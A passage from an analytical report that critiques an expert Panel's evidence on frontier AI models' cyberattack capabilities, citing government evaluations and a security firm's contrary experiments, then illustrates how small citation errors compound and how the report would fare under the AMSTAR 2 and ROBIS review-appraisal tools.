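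Much of the available independent evidence supports the Panel, but the box does not cite either of the following tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's results for a newer version, which by mid-May had taken over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unbeaten network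 in 3 of 10.

The Panel also left out contrary evidence. In April, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that his security firm, AISLE, had given small, cheap models the code containing some of Anthropic's showcase flaws. All eight models found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and one worked out the full OpenBSD attack. AISLE also has a commercial interest, because it sells a competing system.

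The blogger treats this as proof that the Panel's OpenBSD example is false, which goes well beyond what Fort found. Fort writes that the kind of results Anthropic describes are real, and that his experiments don't show that small models could find and exploit such flaws on their own. His team had already picked out the relevant piece of code for the models, and checking that is much easier than searching a whole operating system. When AISLE gave six of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, they also wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. The blogger is also wrong that the Panel cited nothing after the April launch, since it cited Mozilla's post from May.

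Fort's experiments do matter for the policy question. If cheap models that anyone can download can do much of the analysis once a good system has narrowed the search, restricting access to one powerful model will protect the public less than the box implies. A minister considering licences for the most powerful models should hear that argument, even if she rejects it.

The broad claim that frontier models had become much better at cyberattacks was sound in July, but readers cannot check four of the five examples from the box alone. The Panel could have fixed most of this in a few lines by writing "Anthropic reports" before the company's findings, citing the British tests and mentioning the dispute over smaller models. Its reliance on company sources is understandable, since it first met in March, published in July and was describing events from that spring. But the first British test and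 Fort's article were both free online within weeks of the launch.

Neither example shows that anyone used AI to write the report, since people also cite convenient abstracts and repeat company announcements without it. The two claims also can't show how reliable the rest of the report is, because they are not a random sample. One attracted attention because critics had attacked it, and the other because it concerns evidence synthesis.

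### How small losses combine

Each fault in the screening claim is small, and a reader might reasonably forgive them all. Across a whole report, though, small losses add up. Suppose that 99% of a report's claims cite a work that exists, that the work supports the claim in 92% of those cases, and that 85% of the supported claims keep the scope of the original finding. These figures are invented. The share of claims that pass all three checks is

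0.99 × 0.92 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77

Of 100 claims, one cites a work that doesn't exist, about eight cite a real work that doesn't support them, and about 14 overstate a finding. The remaining 77 are sound. Each percentage applies only to the claims that passed the previous check, so multiplying them doesn't assume that the errors are independent.

In this example, an extra hour of checking would help most if spent on whether each claim stays within the scope of its source. Removing every nonexistent reference would raise the share of sound claims from 77% to 78%. Raising the share of claims that stay within scope from 85% to 95% would bring it to almost 87%. Overgeneralized findings mislead the minister far more often than fabricated references do, although fabricated references cause more embarrassment.

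A recommendation usually depends on several claims. If it depends on three and errors are independent, the chance that all three are sound is only 46% (0.774³). In practice, errors probably cluster in sections written in a hurry, which would make the chance somewhat higher. The 77% figure still overstates the report's reliability, because a claim can pass all three checks even if the writers left out studies that contradict it. The calculation also excludes the four cyber examples that have no references.

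### Grading a report that doesn't describe its search

Tracing claims can uncover individual omissions, but readers need a description of the search to judge how likely omissions are. The contents page of the Panel's report lists no methods section. In the introduction, the Panel promises "the best available evidence" but doesn't explain how its members looked for it.

Researchers have two standard tools for appraising systematic reviews, and such a report would rate poorly on both. AMSTAR 2 is a checklist of 16 questions for reviews of health care. Seven are critical, including whether the reviewers wrote a protocol in advance, searched adequately, gave reasons for excluding studies and assessed the risk of bias in those they included. One critical flaw limits confidence in a review to "low", and two or more make it "critically low". A report without a stated search fails at least one critical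 question. It will usually also lack a protocol and a list of excluded studies, so it would almost certainly be rated "critically low".

Assessors use ROBIS to judge how likely it is that reviewers' methods biased their conclusions. It covers the criteria for including studies, the search and selection, the collection and appraisal of data, and the synthesis. Assessors can answer "no information" to a question and rate the concern in that area as "unclear", so a missing description doesn't automatically count as a bad search. But the official knows that relevant studies on both screening and cyberattacks were available and that the Panel didn't cite them where they mattered. She could defend rating the concern about selection on these two topics as "high", whether the members missed those studies or chose to leave them out.

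The Panel never claimed to have written a systematic review, and almost any narrative report by experts, even an excellent one, would get the lowest AMSTAR 2 grade. The minister therefore can't use the grade to decide which expert report to prefer. The grade is still a reason not to assume that no contrary studies exist just because the report mentions none. An advisory body could improve on this by adding a single page that states where its members searched, up to what date, and how they decided which studies to leave out.
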